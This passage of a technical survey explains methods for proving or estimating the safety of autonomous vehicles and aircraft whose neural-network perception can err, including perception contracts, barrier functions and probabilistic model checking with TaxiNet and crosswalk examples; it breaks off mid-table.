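Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, have software derive the requirement. They apply their method to TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. From each camera image, TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and 35° of the line's direction. In the simplest version, the researchers divide distance and heading into three ranges each, so there are nine possible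 states and nine possible estimates. The software then works as follows:

1. It combines the controller with a model of the aircraft's motion and allows the missing network to produce any estimate at any time.
2. It marks every movement that takes the aircraft out of bounds as an error.
3. It traces each error back to the last estimate that could have prevented it.
4. It forbids the sequences of estimates that lead to errors and permits all others. If a sequence could end either safely or in an error, the software forbids it.

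The result is the weakest assumption, the least demanding condition on the network's outputs that keeps the aircraft safe in the model. If the network violates this condition, the modeled aircraft can go out of bounds.

When the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 m to the right of the line and pointing 12° to 35° further right, only a left turn is safe. The controller turns left for three of the nine estimates: the correct one, one that wrongly places the aircraft near the line, and one that wrongly reports it pointing straight ahead. An ordinary accuracy test would count the last two as errors, although neither changes what the aircraft does. A perception contract lists the permitted estimates for each true state. Researchers can also build one from data.

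Păsăreanu and colleagues publish error frequencies for TaxiNet, based on 11,108 images. For an aircraft in this position, the network reports the correct distance range 60.2% of the time and the correct heading range 51.6% of the time. If the two errors are independent, as the researchers' model assumes, both ranges are correct 31% of the time, but the estimate is safe 74% of the time. The network therefore fails the derived requirement about a quarter of the time, even though that requirement is far easier to meet than perfect accuracy. The researchers' model is strict here because it counts any command except a left turn as an immediate failure, even if the aircraft is only 3 m from the line.

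Finer divisions reduce this problem but require more computation. With 101 distance ranges, the model of the controller and aircraft had 92,709 states, and a laptop took 82 seconds to derive an assumption with 301 states.

A condition that the network must always meet may be impossible to satisfy in practice. Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023), in *Pacti*, present a tool that can derive a minimum detection rate instead. It describes each component by a contract, which pairs assumptions A about the component's inputs with guarantees G about its outputs. If the whole system has the contract (A, G) and the controller has the contract (A′, G′), an operation called the quotient gives the least demanding contract for the missing perception module:

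- Assumptions: A ∧ (¬A′ ∨ G′)
- Guarantees: (A′ ∧ G) ∨ ¬A ∨ (A′ ∧ ¬G′)

The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". The central part, A′ ∧ G, requires perception to supply what the controller assumes and the whole system to meet its guarantee. The other parts remove this requirement when the system's assumptions do not hold or the controller has failed to meet its own guarantee.

In their example, a car approaches a crosswalk from a distance d between 1 and 10 units. If a pedestrian is there, the car must behave safely with probability at least 0.99(1 − 0.1d). Let TP be the share of pedestrians the network recognises. The controller's contract assumes that TP is at least 0.6, and guarantees safe behaviour with probability at least 1.58·TP − 0.622. Perception must make this guarantee at least as high as the system's requirement:

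1.58·TP − 0.622 ≥ 0.99(1 − 0.1d), which gives TP ≥ 1.02 − 0.063d

The network must therefore recognise about 96% of pedestrians at a distance of 1 and 71% at a distance of 5. Beyond a distance of about 6.7, the controller's minimum of 60% is the stricter limit.

These numbers only illustrate the method. The system's requirement is just 89% at a distance of 1 and falls to zero at 10. Incer and colleagues obtained the controller's guarantee by fitting a straight line to results at sampled detection rates, so it holds only within the range they sampled. The car chooses its action from the latest detection, and the detection probabilities come from a confusion matrix, a table of how often the network reports each class for each true class. The resulting requirement constrains the detection rate but not how many misses can occur in a row.

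The version of Pacti in the 2023 paper works with linear inequalities. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) applies the same contract operations to a form of temporal logic that engineers can use to specify how a system must behave over a sequence of steps.

### Scores that weigh errors by their consequences

Another approach keeps a single score for perception but makes dangerous errors count more. In 2020, Philion, Kar and Fidler proposed running a planner twice on the same scene, once with the ground truth and once with the network's detections. The planner gives a probability for each place the car might go next, and the score measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ.

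In a simplified case with two options, the planner brakes with probability 0.9 when it knows about a pedestrian and 0.1 when the network misses that pedestrian. The score for this error is 0.9·ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.9) = 1.76. If the network misses a parked car behind the vehicle and the plan stays the same, the score is zero.

*EPSM*, published in December 2025, works without a planner. It scores how critical each object is, from 0 to 1, based on how soon and how closely the object will approach the car. The part based on time to collision is close to 1 at one second and close to 0 at four seconds. *EPSM* also estimates how severe the injuries from a collision would be, using models fitted to real crash data. The object safety score combines the two, and the worst case counts 16 times as much as an ordinary one. *EPSM* combines this score with one for lane detection and lowers the total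 if a missed object lies in a lane that the network has located wrongly.

In the intersection example from the previous section, the object safety score fell from 0.74 to 0.04 while the F1 score stayed high. Across 159 scenarios that each contained a collision, the F1 score averaged 0.974 and the object safety score averaged 0.697.

These results show that the score reflects dangerous misses that F1 obscures, but they don't show that it predicts crashes. The collisions were already in the dataset, so the detector's output could not affect them. The detections came from a statistical model of a sensor, not from a neural network. *EPSM* acknowledges that the score cannot guarantee a vehicle's safety.

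Some evidence from closed-loop tests supports weighting. Schreier and colleagues found that average precision predicted collisions slightly better when it gave nearby objects more weight, though they tested all the detectors with the same planner.

Faults in a planner also distort any score based on it. The driving model that Cercola and colleagues tested planned almost the same distance regardless of the gap to the object ahead, so a score based on it would barely penalize missing a stopped car. *EPSM* avoids this problem, but its time and distance thresholds don't account for the car's brakes or the state of the road, so it cannot replace a stopping-distance calculation for a particular vehicle.

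## Proving safety from bounds on perception error

Once engineers have a bound on perception error, they can try to prove that the vehicle stays safe as long as the error stays within that bound. The proof is difficult because perception error affects where the vehicle goes, which in turn affects later errors.

### A linear vehicle with a known model

*Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) solved this problem for a simple kind of vehicle. The vehicle's next state is a linear function of its current state, the command and any disturbance. Engineers know the coefficients exactly, so only the camera and the network are unknown.

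The proof makes two assumptions about the network. On the training images, its error never exceeds R₀. Within a distance r of each training state, the error also changes smoothly, by at most S for each unit of distance from that state. If the vehicle is a distance D from the nearest training state, its perception error e therefore satisfies

e ≤ R₀ + S·D

The controller supplies a second inequality:

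D ≤ δ + Φ·e

Here δ is how far the vehicle would stray from the training states with perfect perception. The number Φ measures how strongly the controller reacts to errors. It is the largest deviation that a sequence of errors, each no bigger than 1, can build up over time. Substituting each inequality into the other gives

D ≤ (δ + Φ·R₀)/(1 − S·Φ) and e ≤ (R₀ + S·δ)/(1 − S·Φ)

(The formula for e printed in the paper lacks the S in front of δ, which makes the bound too small when S is greater than 1.)

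Suppose R₀ = 0.05 m, S = 0.2, δ = 0.1 m and Φ = 2. The vehicle then stays within 0.33 m of its training data, and the error stays below 0.12 m. For a more reactive controller with Φ = 4, the first formula gives a distance of 1.5 m from the training data, so the proof fails if the smoothness assumption holds only within 1 m. At Φ = 5, S·Φ reaches 1 and there is no bound, because each error can cause a deviation that produces an equally large new error.

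Dean and colleagues show that this condition is necessary for some vehicles by constructing an error function with slope S that makes such a vehicle unstable as soon as S·Φ reaches 1.

Engineers have to estimate S from data. They sample densely around each training state, take the steepest change in error they find, and add a margin for what lies between the samples. The margin depends on another smoothness constant, which they have to assume. The number of samples needed also rises steeply with the number of state variables. A grid with a spacing of one tenth of r needs about 100 points around each training state for two variables, and about a million for six.

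Dean and colleagues tested the method with dashboard images from the CARLA simulator, using a network trained on about 30,000 of them. The simulated vehicle moved like a point that can accelerate independently in two directions, a much simpler motion than a car's. Over 200 runs, controllers designed to meet the condition stayed near the training data, while two standard designs drifted away from it until perception failed. The main analysis treats the image as a function of the vehicle's state alone, so it covers changes in light or weather only if their effect on the network has a known bound.

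### Barrier functions with a margin for error

Most vehicles are not linear. For these, engineers often use a barrier function B(s), which is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. The controller may choose any command that satisfies

dB/dt ≥ −α·B

where α is a positive constant in the simplest version. As the vehicle approaches the edge, B shrinks, and so does the speed at which the vehicle may continue towards it. At the edge that speed is zero, so the vehicle never crosses.

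Suppose a car must stay within 1 m of the lane centre, and y is its position to the left of centre. For the left edge, B = 1 − y. With α = 1 per second, a car at y = 0.8 m may drift left at no more than 0.2 m/s.

This rule needs the true position. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, replace it with a stricter rule that uses only the estimate ŝ and a bound ε on its error:

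dB/dt (calculated at ŝ) − ε·(L₁ + L₂·|u|) ≥ −α·B(ŝ)

L₁ bounds how much the terms that don't involve the command can change between the estimated state and the true one. L₂ does the same for the effect of the command u. In the example, the command is a sideways speed that has the same effect everywhere, so L₂ is zero and L₁ is 1 per second. If the estimate is 0.8 m and could be wrong by 0.1 m, the car may drift left at no more than 0.1 m/s, as if it were at 0.9 m. In a real car, the effect of steering depends on the heading, so L₂ is positive and the rule also discourages large commands when the heading is uncertain.

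The right edge needs its own condition. If the error can exceed 1 m, the two conditions conflict, because the car could be at either edge and no single movement is safe in both cases. Dean and colleagues derive a formula for the largest tolerable error in each state and turn it into a rule for collecting training data. The rule assumes a simplified model in which error falls with the square root of the number of nearby training images. Halving the tolerable error then requires roughly four times as many images, so engineers should collect the most data in the states where the tolerable error is smallest.

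Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled machine that must balance, with a fixed camera watching it. Software learned to estimate the Segway's position and tilt from 800 labelled images. The Segway left its safe set under an ordinary barrier rule but stayed inside it under the stricter rule, which was set for errors up to 0.2. The largest error in the safe run was 0.201, slightly above the bound the guarantee assumes. The learned component used a simpler method than a neural network. Dean and colleagues acknowledge that the proof needs an error bound at every state, whereas machine-learning theory mostly deals with average error.

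Sometimes no command satisfies the stricter rule. Engineers often let the controller break the rule slightly, but then the proof no longer guarantees safety. They can instead accept a bound that holds only with some probability. Mitra and colleagues describe a barrier method that uses calibration data to find a region likely to contain the true state. For a simulated race car with noisy lidar, the method guaranteed safety with 75% probability.

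### What a perception contract requires

A single error bound has to allow for the worst error anywhere. According to Mitra and colleagues, this works where the surroundings hardly change but becomes too restrictive as conditions vary. A perception contract M instead gives each true state s its own set of permitted estimates, M(s). If R is the invariant set and E is the set of environments under consideration, the contract must meet two conditions:

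- **Conformance:** for every state s in R and every environment e in E, the module's estimate lies in M(s).
- **Correctness:** for every state s in R and every estimate in M(s), the controller's command keeps the next state in R.

Conformance and correctness together prove safety one step at a time. If the vehicle is in R, conformance guarantees that the estimate is in M(s), and correctness then guarantees that the next state is in R. The same argument applies at every later step, so the vehicle stays in R.

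Correctness involves only the contract, the controller and the vehicle's motion, so established verification tools can handle it. Only conformance involves the camera and network. A larger M(s) makes conformance easier to achieve, because it allows a wider range of network outputs, but makes correctness harder, because the controller must handle that wider range.

### A lane-keeping contract by hand

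The simplified lane-keeping car from earlier moves according to y′ = y − 0.1ŷ, where ŷ is its estimated position to the left of centre. Let R be the positions within 1 m of the centre. Correctness requires −1 ≤ y − 0.1ŷ ≤ 1, which rearranges to

10(y − 1) ≤ ŷ ≤ 10(y + 1)

| True position y | Permitted estimates ŷ |
|---|---|
| 0 m | −10 to 10 m |
| 0.5 m | −5 to 15 m |
| 0.9 m | −1 to 19 m |
| 1.0 m | 0 to 20 m |

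The largest values are artefacts of the simplified equation, which ignores the steering limit, but the pattern still illustrates Carlone's remark to Quanta Magazine that "you don't need perfect perception." At the left edge, the network only has to avoid estimating that the car is right of centre, and in the middle of the lane almost any estimate is harmless for one step. A single error bound for all positions could be no larger than 1 m.

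The next step is to see whether a real network fits. Suppose test images show that its estimates are pulled towards the centre, averaging 0.8y, and lie within 0.3 m of that average. The fitted contract is

M(y) = [0.8y − 0.3, 0.8y + 0.3]

On the left side of the lane, the smallest estimate is the most dangerous because it produces the weakest correction. It gives y′ = y − 0.1(0.8y − 0.3) = 0.92y + 0.03, which is at most 0.95 m. The right side is symmetric, so the contract is correct.

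Suppose the engineer adds images taken with a low sun, and the spread grows from 0.3 m to 1.2 m. At y = 1 m the contract now permits an estimate of −0.4 m, which makes the car steer further left, to 1.04 m, so the contract is no longer correct. The largest spread that would work is 0.8 m.

### Letting the safety requirement set the size

In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues build contracts by calculating that largest spread automatically. They apply the method to the simulated electric car with LaneNet, travelling at 2.8 m/s.

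They divided the car's possible starting positions and headings into a grid of 40, 80 or 160 cells. In each cell, they used linear regression on labelled images to find the centre of the set of permitted estimates, which accounts for any consistent bias in the network. They then used an optimisation program to search for the unsafe estimate closest to that centre, and set the permitted radius slightly smaller than the distance between them, so the resulting contract is correct by construction.

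The researchers also inserted the contract into the controller's C code and verified the combination with CBMC, a tool that analyses C programs. This covers differences between the formulas and the software, such as the code's use of a different arctangent function to avoid dividing by zero. Building the contract for the finest grid took less than 23 minutes.

Hsieh and colleagues tested whether LaneNet stays inside the contract by generating at least 300 images per cell, covering three types of road at dawn and in daytime. That many images give 90% confidence that the true share of estimates inside the contract is at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured share. The confidence applies to each cell separately, so on average up to 16 of the 160 bounds could be wrong.

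Conformance rose when the researchers used smaller cells, and again when they tested only on the two-lane road. On the finest grid, several cells scored above 90%. But conformance was close to zero in the middle of the lane, where the car is safest.

The cause was the requirement Hsieh and colleagues had chosen, that a combined measure of the car's distance and angle from the ideal line never increase. This is stricter than keeping the car in a region. In the hand-worked example, a car 0.05 m left of centre would meet such a requirement only if the estimate were between 0 and 1 m. The fitted centre is 0.04 m, so the permitted radius is also 0.04 m, far smaller than the network's spread of 0.3 m. When they required only that the combined measure stay below a fixed limit, the problem in the middle disappeared. Conformance remained poor when the car was far to one side and pointing outwards,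 where errors really are dangerous. A farm robot that steers by camera between rows of corn showed much the same pattern under the original requirement.

A contract can also take a more flexible shape than a ball around a regression line. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) uses a decision-tree learner to propose a logical formula for the permitted estimates. A verification program then searches for a case where the formula would let the vehicle leave its invariant set. If it finds one, the learner adds that case to its data and proposes a new formula. The final contract must also include every estimate that the network produced on the available images.

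### Narrowing the operating conditions

Both of these methods take the environment as given. *Refining Perception Contracts* instead searches for environmental conditions under which a contract can work. In its main example, an aircraft approaches a runway from 2.3 km away, at a height of 120 m and a speed of 10 m/s. A neural network finds known points on the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation estimates the aircraft's position and orientation from them. The aircraft must stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway.

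The algorithm works as follows:

1. It samples aircraft states and lighting conditions and records the network's estimate for each.
2. It fits the centre of M by regression. It then fits a radius, which varies with the state, so that a chosen share of the estimates falls inside.
3. It calculates every state that the aircraft could reach if perception returned any estimate permitted by M.
4. If all these states are inside the boxes, it stops. If at some moment all of them are outside, it reports a counterexample. Otherwise, it splits the starting states into smaller groups, removes some of the lighting conditions, and repeats the process.

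The conditions always shrink towards a nominal case, in which the aircraft is known to land safely from at least one starting state.

The researchers wanted 99.9% confidence that the true conformance was at least 90%. To allow for sampling error, they required at least 91% of the samples to conform. A margin of one percentage point requires ln(1/0.001)/(2 × 0.01²), or about 34,500, samples, and they used 40,000. After 12 rounds of narrowing, the algorithm found a contract that was correct and contained 92.4% of the estimates. The formula applies to samples not used to fit the contract, but the algorithm fits and scores the contract on the same samples. With 40,000 samples, the effect is probably small.

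The set of conditions that remained has an irregular shape. On the simulator's scale, where normal ambient light is 1.0, most conditions below 0.6 or above 1.15 were removed. Some conditions with nearly normal light were also removed, where the sun was about 14° to 23° from the runway direction and glare hid the runway points. Yet at the same sun angles, ambient light of 0.4 to 0.6 was acceptable because the sun made up for the dimness. An engineer who set separate limits for brightness and sun angle would have missed this interaction.

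Simulated landings matched the analysis. All 30 random landings inside the surviving conditions met the requirement, while eight out of ten in the excluded conditions violated it. When the researchers widened the ranges of starting distances and starting heights, the latter from 118–122 m to 100–140 m, the algorithm found a counterexample, a group of starting states and lighting conditions from which all 30 test landings failed.

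The same method worked less well for a drone flying through gates. The drone's position estimates were much more sensitive to fog and darkness, and the researchers lowered the conformance target to 70%. After 23 rounds, the algorithm found a small region around clear, bright conditions, with a measured conformance of 72.4%. All 20 test flights inside this region were safe, and 19 of the 20 outside it failed.

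### Proving that the vehicle returns to its path

An invariant set guarantees only that the vehicle stays within limits, so a car could meet this requirement while wandering forever between two positions near the edge of the lane. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji et al., 2025) also requires the vehicle to approach its intended path.

They use a Lyapunov function V, which measures how far the vehicle is from where it should be. Correctness now means that V decreases for every permitted estimate until the vehicle reaches a target region. In the hand-worked example, V could be y². The car moves towards the centre whenever the estimate is on the correct side of the centre, and the contract M(y) = [0.8y − 0.3, 0.8y + 0.3] ensures this when the car is more than 0.375 m away. The car therefore closes in on the strip within 0.375 m of the centre, which is a much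 stronger result than staying within 1 m.

Li and colleagues applied this to a version of the landing system. The target region corresponds to being less than 3.6 m from the planned approach. They divided the aircraft's possible states into a fine grid and used CROWN, which bounds the outputs of neural networks, to calculate the maximum rate at which V could change in each cell. If V might not decrease somewhere outside the target region, the algorithm narrowed the conditions and fitted a new contract.

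The study used two sets of images. One came from a simulator with varying ambient light and sun angle, as in the earlier landing study. The other came from Google Earth views of Heathrow and O'Hare airports, with varying light and snow. For both sets, the algorithm found a contract and a range of conditions in which it could prove that the aircraft converges to its path. The Google Earth images make the scenery more realistic, but the study did not include real flights. The aircraft model is also simple, as the controller sets speed and rotation rates directly and there is no wind.

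### The proof is conditional on conformance

Every proof of this kind has the form "if the network conforms to the error bound, the vehicle is safe". That implication is proved mathematically, but the evidence that the network conforms comes from samples. A critic can fairly object that the proof moves the uncertainty about the network into an assumption without removing it.

Astorga and colleagues accept that nobody can formally prove conformance without a specification for images. Some researchers do model the camera and scene mathematically, but only for simple surroundings. Astorga and colleagues argue that engineers can instead test conformance extensively, using images from the field and synthetic images of rare events. The contract also makes each test more informative. A car on a dry road may stay in its lane despite an estimate that would have been dangerous at a higher speed or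 on a wet surface. Engineers who check only the car's behavior would count this test as a success, but they can detect the error by comparing the estimate with the contract, provided that the ground truth is available.

This is a good argument for using contracts in testing. The published conformance rates are nevertheless far below what the proofs require.

| Study | Estimates inside the contract, on sampled images | Estimates inside the contract, during simulated flights |
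|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping (Hsieh and colleagues) | from near zero to over 90%, depending on the cell | not applicable |
| Aircraft landing (*Refining Perception Contracts*) | 92.4% | 98.6% over 30 landings |
| Drone through gates (*Refining Perception Contracts*) | 72.4% | 93.6% over 20 flights |

The rates are higher during flights because a well-controlled vehicle spends most of its time in states where perception works well. But the proof assumes that every estimate conforms. About 410 of the roughly 30,000 estimates from the 30 landings fell outside the contract, or about 14 per landing. Unless these were concentrated in a few landings, most landings violated the proof's assumption. One landing left the set of states that the analysis had calculated as reachable, although it stayed inside the required boxes.

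The proof therefore doesn't explain why all 30 landings were safe. They were probably safe because feedback corrected isolated errors before they could build up. Treated purely as a statistical test, 30 landings without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 9.5%.

Showing that a contract holds throughout almost every landing would take much stronger evidence. If each landing used 1,000 estimates and violations were independent, keeping 95% of landings free of violations would require that fewer than about one estimate in 20,000 fall outside the contract. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 58,000 samples with no violations. Engineers could enlarge M until it covered the rare errors, but the larger contract might no longer be correct.

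More samples help only if they represent actual use, and changing the controller alone can make them unrepresentative. Dean and colleagues point out, in their work on vehicles with linear dynamics, that a new controller takes the vehicle to different places, where its camera captures different images.

A contract of this kind depends only on the current state, but the drone's perception software also used earlier images, so its accuracy depended on the path flown. The researchers therefore sampled along the planned route, so the measured conformance may not apply to another route through the same room.

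Driving simulations by Miao and colleagues suggest that conformance failures matter in practice. They used approximate contracts in reverse, inferring possible true states from an estimate while the car was moving. This prevented 33 of 45 safety violations, and they attribute the other 12 to imperfect conformance.

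## Calculating accident probability from perception error rates

A perception contract provides no guarantee once an estimate falls outside it, which happened about 14 times per flight in the simulated landings described above. Engineers can instead measure how often each kind of error occurs in each situation and calculate how often these errors combine to cause an accident. A table of error rates replaces the camera and the network, so the calculation works for a network of any size.

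### From a table of errors to a model of the aircraft

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) did this for TaxiNet, Boeing's taxiing network, in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*. They kept the earlier limits of 8 m from the centreline and 35° from its direction. They divided distance into five ranges (centre, near left, far left, near right and far right) and heading into three (left, straight and right). Boeing supplied 11,108 images with known positions. TaxiNet chose the correct distance range for 62% of them and the correct heading range for 70%.

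This is the confusion matrix for heading:

| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 7,035 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives a probability. When the aircraft points straight ahead, TaxiNet reports "straight" with probability 4,748/7,035 = 0.675, "left" with probability 0.304 and "right" with probability 0.021. Another matrix covers distance and gives probabilities of 0.842 for "centre", 0.010 for "near left" and 0.148 for "near right" when the aircraft is on the centreline.

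The researchers then added a simple controller and a simple model of motion:

- If the estimate places the aircraft at the centre, the controller steers against the reported heading, or goes straight on if the reported heading is straight.
- If the estimate places the aircraft to the left, the controller turns right, unless the reported heading is already to the right, in which case it goes straight on. The rule for the right side is the mirror image.
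- A turn from a straight heading changes the heading by one range and moves the aircraft one range to that side. A turn back straightens the heading.
- An aircraft that goes straight on while pointing to one side moves one range to that side. If it turns further in the direction it already points, it exceeds the heading limit.

The controller and the motion follow fixed rules, and the estimates have known probabilities, so the loop is a Markov chain. PRISM, a probabilistic model-checking program, calculates the probability that such a chain reaches a failure within a given number of steps. The calculation took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop for a limit of 30 steps.

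### Two moves by hand

If the aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead, it can exceed the heading limit within two moves only by turning the same way both times.

It turns right on the first move if TaxiNet reports "centre" and "left", or reports "near left" with any heading except "right":

0.842 × 0.304 + 0.010 × 0.979 = 0.266

The aircraft is now near right and pointing right. In this position, TaxiNet reports "centre" with probability 0.339 and "near left" with probability 0.001. The same two combinations of reports cause another right turn:

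0.339 × 0.107 + 0.001 × 0.484 = 0.037

The probability of both turns is 0.266 × 0.037, or about 0.98%. Two left turns add only about 0.0005%, because TaxiNet never output "right" for an aircraft that pointed left.

Almost all of this risk comes from one entry in the heading matrix, the 211 images in which the aircraft pointed right but TaxiNet output "left". Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the camera's position may explain why the network does worse when the aircraft points right. A developer who saw only the 70% accuracy score would not know to collect more images taken while the aircraft points right.

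With a third move, the published probabilities give a 1.7% chance of exceeding the heading limit and a 0.9% chance of leaving the taxiway. The model omits the aircraft's speed, so a move doesn't correspond to a fixed time and these figures can't be converted to an hourly failure rate.

### Discarding images that the network is likely to misjudge

The researchers also tested a run-time check for patterns inside the network that tend to accompany errors. They derived the patterns from a separate set of 5,554 images. One pattern, made up of eight conditions on the values of individual neurons, matched 755 of those images, and TaxiNet was wrong by more than 1 m or 5° on every one.

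When an image matches a pattern, the system discards it and takes another. Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 passed the check. On these, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 65.8% for distance and from 70.0% to 76% for heading. Safety improved more, since repeating the two-move calculation with the new probabilities gives a risk of 0.43%, less than half the original. The check happens to remove many of the most dangerous errors, cutting the share of right-pointing aircraft that TaxiNet reports as pointing left from 10.7% to 4.8%.

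The system aborts after ten failed checks in a row. Each image fails with probability 0.179, so in the model the chance of ten failures is 0.179¹⁰, or about one in 30 million. But this assumes that images fail independently. If TaxiNet's image fails the check because the taxiway is dark, the next nine images will be dark too, and the system could abort far more often.

*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) presents DeepDECS, a method that uses checks of this kind to design the controller itself. DeepDECS applies several checks to each output of the network. One requires the network's calibrated confidence to be at least 80%, and another tests whether a small change to the input would change the answer. The method measures a separate confusion matrix for every combination of passes and failures, then searches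 for the best response to each combination.

In their example, a mobile robot may meet another one crossing its path. At each waypoint it either proceeds or waits, and it must complete its journey without a collision with probability at least 0.9. Suppose that 80% of "clear path" reports pass both checks and that 2% of these are wrong, compared with 30% of the rest. A robot that proceeds after every "clear path" report collides 7.6% of the time and gets through three encounters safely with probability 0.79. If it waits whenever a check fails, and waiting always avoids the collision, the probability rises to 0.95, but the journey takes longer.

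These error rates apply to one trained network. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends DeepDECS to build a new controller when the network changes.

### How much the sample matters

The probabilities above all come from a finite number of images. To allow for this, Păsăreanu and colleagues used FACT, a tool that converts the counts into a confidence interval for the final failure probability. They could not get beyond a limit of four steps, which allows three moves in their code, within two hours of computing. FACT derives one formula for the failure probability in terms of all the unknown error rates, then searches for the formula's highest and lowest values. Both tasks grow quickly with the number of steps.

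To get even that far, the researchers left out errors that never occurred in the data. An error that never occurs in 2,101 images could still have a true rate of up to 0.14%, at 95% confidence. Including these errors made little difference when the limit was three steps.

With 211 errors in 1,972 images, the 95% confidence interval for that error rate is about 9.3% to 12.1%. By a rough calculation, this sampling error alone would put the two-move risk between 0.85% and 1.1%. Whether the images represent real operation is a much bigger uncertainty.

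### Error rates that depend on distance

For a car approaching an obstacle, the error rate also depends on distance. Badithela and colleagues, in *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a thesis chapter based on papers from 2021 and 2023, therefore use a separate confusion matrix for each 10 m of distance. They ran PointPillars, a network that detects objects in lidar data, on 6,019 scans from nuScenes, a public set of recorded city drives. Their counts give the following detection rates:

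| Distance | Pedestrians classified correctly | Vehicles and obstacles classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 m | 64% | 90% |
| 11–20 m | 66% | 86% |
| 21–30 m | 62% | 77% |
| 31–40 m | 60% | 69% |
| 41–50 m | no labelled pedestrians | 62% |
| All distances | 63% | 76% |

A single matrix would use 76% for vehicles and obstacles at every distance. That figure is too low close to the car and too high at 45 m, where a fast car may already need to brake.

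The researchers built a Markov chain for a car that must stop just before a crosswalk if, and only if, a pedestrian is there. The chain divides the road into 1 m cells. For each cell, they used the matrix for the current distance and added the probabilities of all detections that would lead the controller to the same next position and speed. The crosswalk requirement derived with the Pacti tool, described earlier, is based on the same kind of chain.

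The matrix should also count only errors that affect the controller. Suppose two pedestrians are waiting and the network finds each with probability 0.64. It finds both with probability 0.41 but at least one with probability 0.87, and finding one is enough to make the car stop. Badithela and colleagues therefore score statements such as "there is a pedestrian" instead of individual objects. This can be too generous, because the statement would be scored as correct if the network detected a pedestrian behind the car but missed one in front. They corrected this by dividing each distance band into patches about as wide as a car. Within 10 m, the score for areas containing only pedestrians fell from 72% to 65%.

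The chain also showed that maximising recall isn't always best, because a detector that reports pedestrians too readily makes the car stop when it should not. The calculated probabilities of meeting the requirement were far below the 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁹ that safety-critical systems often need. Badithela and colleagues attribute this partly to using only lidar and partly to leaving tracking out of their model.

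### Replacing each error rate with a range

Even with distance bands, each rate is only an estimate, and it averages over all positions in the band. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) deals with both problems by giving each band a range of detection probabilities.

One of their tests uses an artificial detector whose true detection probability at a distance of x metres is 1/(1 + e^(0.1(x − 35))). This falls from 62% at 30 m to 50% at 35 m. Suppose an engineer has 1,000 samples from this band and the detector finds the obstacle in 560 of them. The method works as follows:

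1. It calculates a confidence interval for the average detection probability. If there are ten bands and the engineer wants 95% confidence in all of them together, each interval needs 99.5% confidence. Here it runs from about 52% to 60%.
2. It fits a smooth curve, called a logistic regression, to the data from all distances, and measures how much the curve changes within the band. Here the change is about 12 percentage points.
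3. It widens the interval by that amount at both ends, to about 39% to 73%.

The first interval contains the average but not the 62% at the near end of the band or the 50% at the far end, both of which fall within the widened interval.

The result is an interval Markov decision process, a model that gives a range for each transition probability and leaves some choices open. The choices arise because a cell doesn't specify the car's exact position, so the car could move into any of several cells next. PRISM finds the probabilities and choices that make a crash most likely and those that make it least likely, and returns a range for the crash probability.

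Wider bands contain more samples, which narrows the confidence intervals. But the detection probability also varies more within a wider band, so the intervals have to be widened more to account for that variation.

### The emergency-braking test

Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method in the CARLA simulator with a car approaching a stationary red Toyota Prius. The detector was a version of YOLO11, a widely used image-recognition network. When it detected the Prius, the controller chose no braking, light braking or full braking based on distance and speed, but the car didn't brake when the detector missed the Prius.

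To measure the detector, the researchers drove towards the Prius 500 times at a constant 6 m/s from about 210 m away, which produced 181,000 samples. They then ran the complete braking system 500 times from 50 m away at 20 m/s. The car had to stay more than 5 m from the obstacle. It crashed 330 times, a rate of 66% (95% confidence interval 62% to 70%). The system was deliberately simple, so little can be inferred about production cars, but the predictions can be compared with this measured rate.

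| Model of the detector | Did its range contain the measured rate? |
|---|---|
| Full method | at every band width |
| Confidence intervals without widening | only with narrow bands |
| Point estimates without intervals | never |
| Intervals from the fitted curve alone | not with narrow bands |

The fitted curve did much better with the artificial detector, whose true detection probability follows exactly that type of curve, than with YOLO11, whose probability does not. This mismatch also matters for the full method, because its guarantee assumes that the curve changes at least as much within each band as the true detection probability does. A sudden drop in the true probability at one distance could violate that assumption. Cleaveland and colleagues acknowledge that wide bands make the predicted ranges very conservative.

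The 181,000 samples also contain less information than 181,000 independent samples would, because each approach contributed about nine similar-looking images to every 5 m band of road. If all nine always gave the same result, each band would contain 500 independent samples instead of about 4,300, and its confidence interval should be nearly three times as wide.

### When the environment changes

A range calculated in one environment may be wrong in another. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided Boeing's images into bright and dark ones and found that TaxiNet's heading accuracy was 91.25% on the bright images and 53.87% on the dark ones. When the aircraft was on the centreline in the dark and pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet's output was "pointing left" for 621 images and the correct state for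 499.

The researchers built a separate matrix for each kind of light. They used combined states for distance and heading, which removes the earlier study's assumption that errors in the two are independent. They then calculated the probability of failure over two periods of 20 time steps. The figures assume that the aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead, with a probability of about 0.9 or more, and that the remaining probability is spread over the other starting states in the worst possible way.

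| Light during the two periods | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% |
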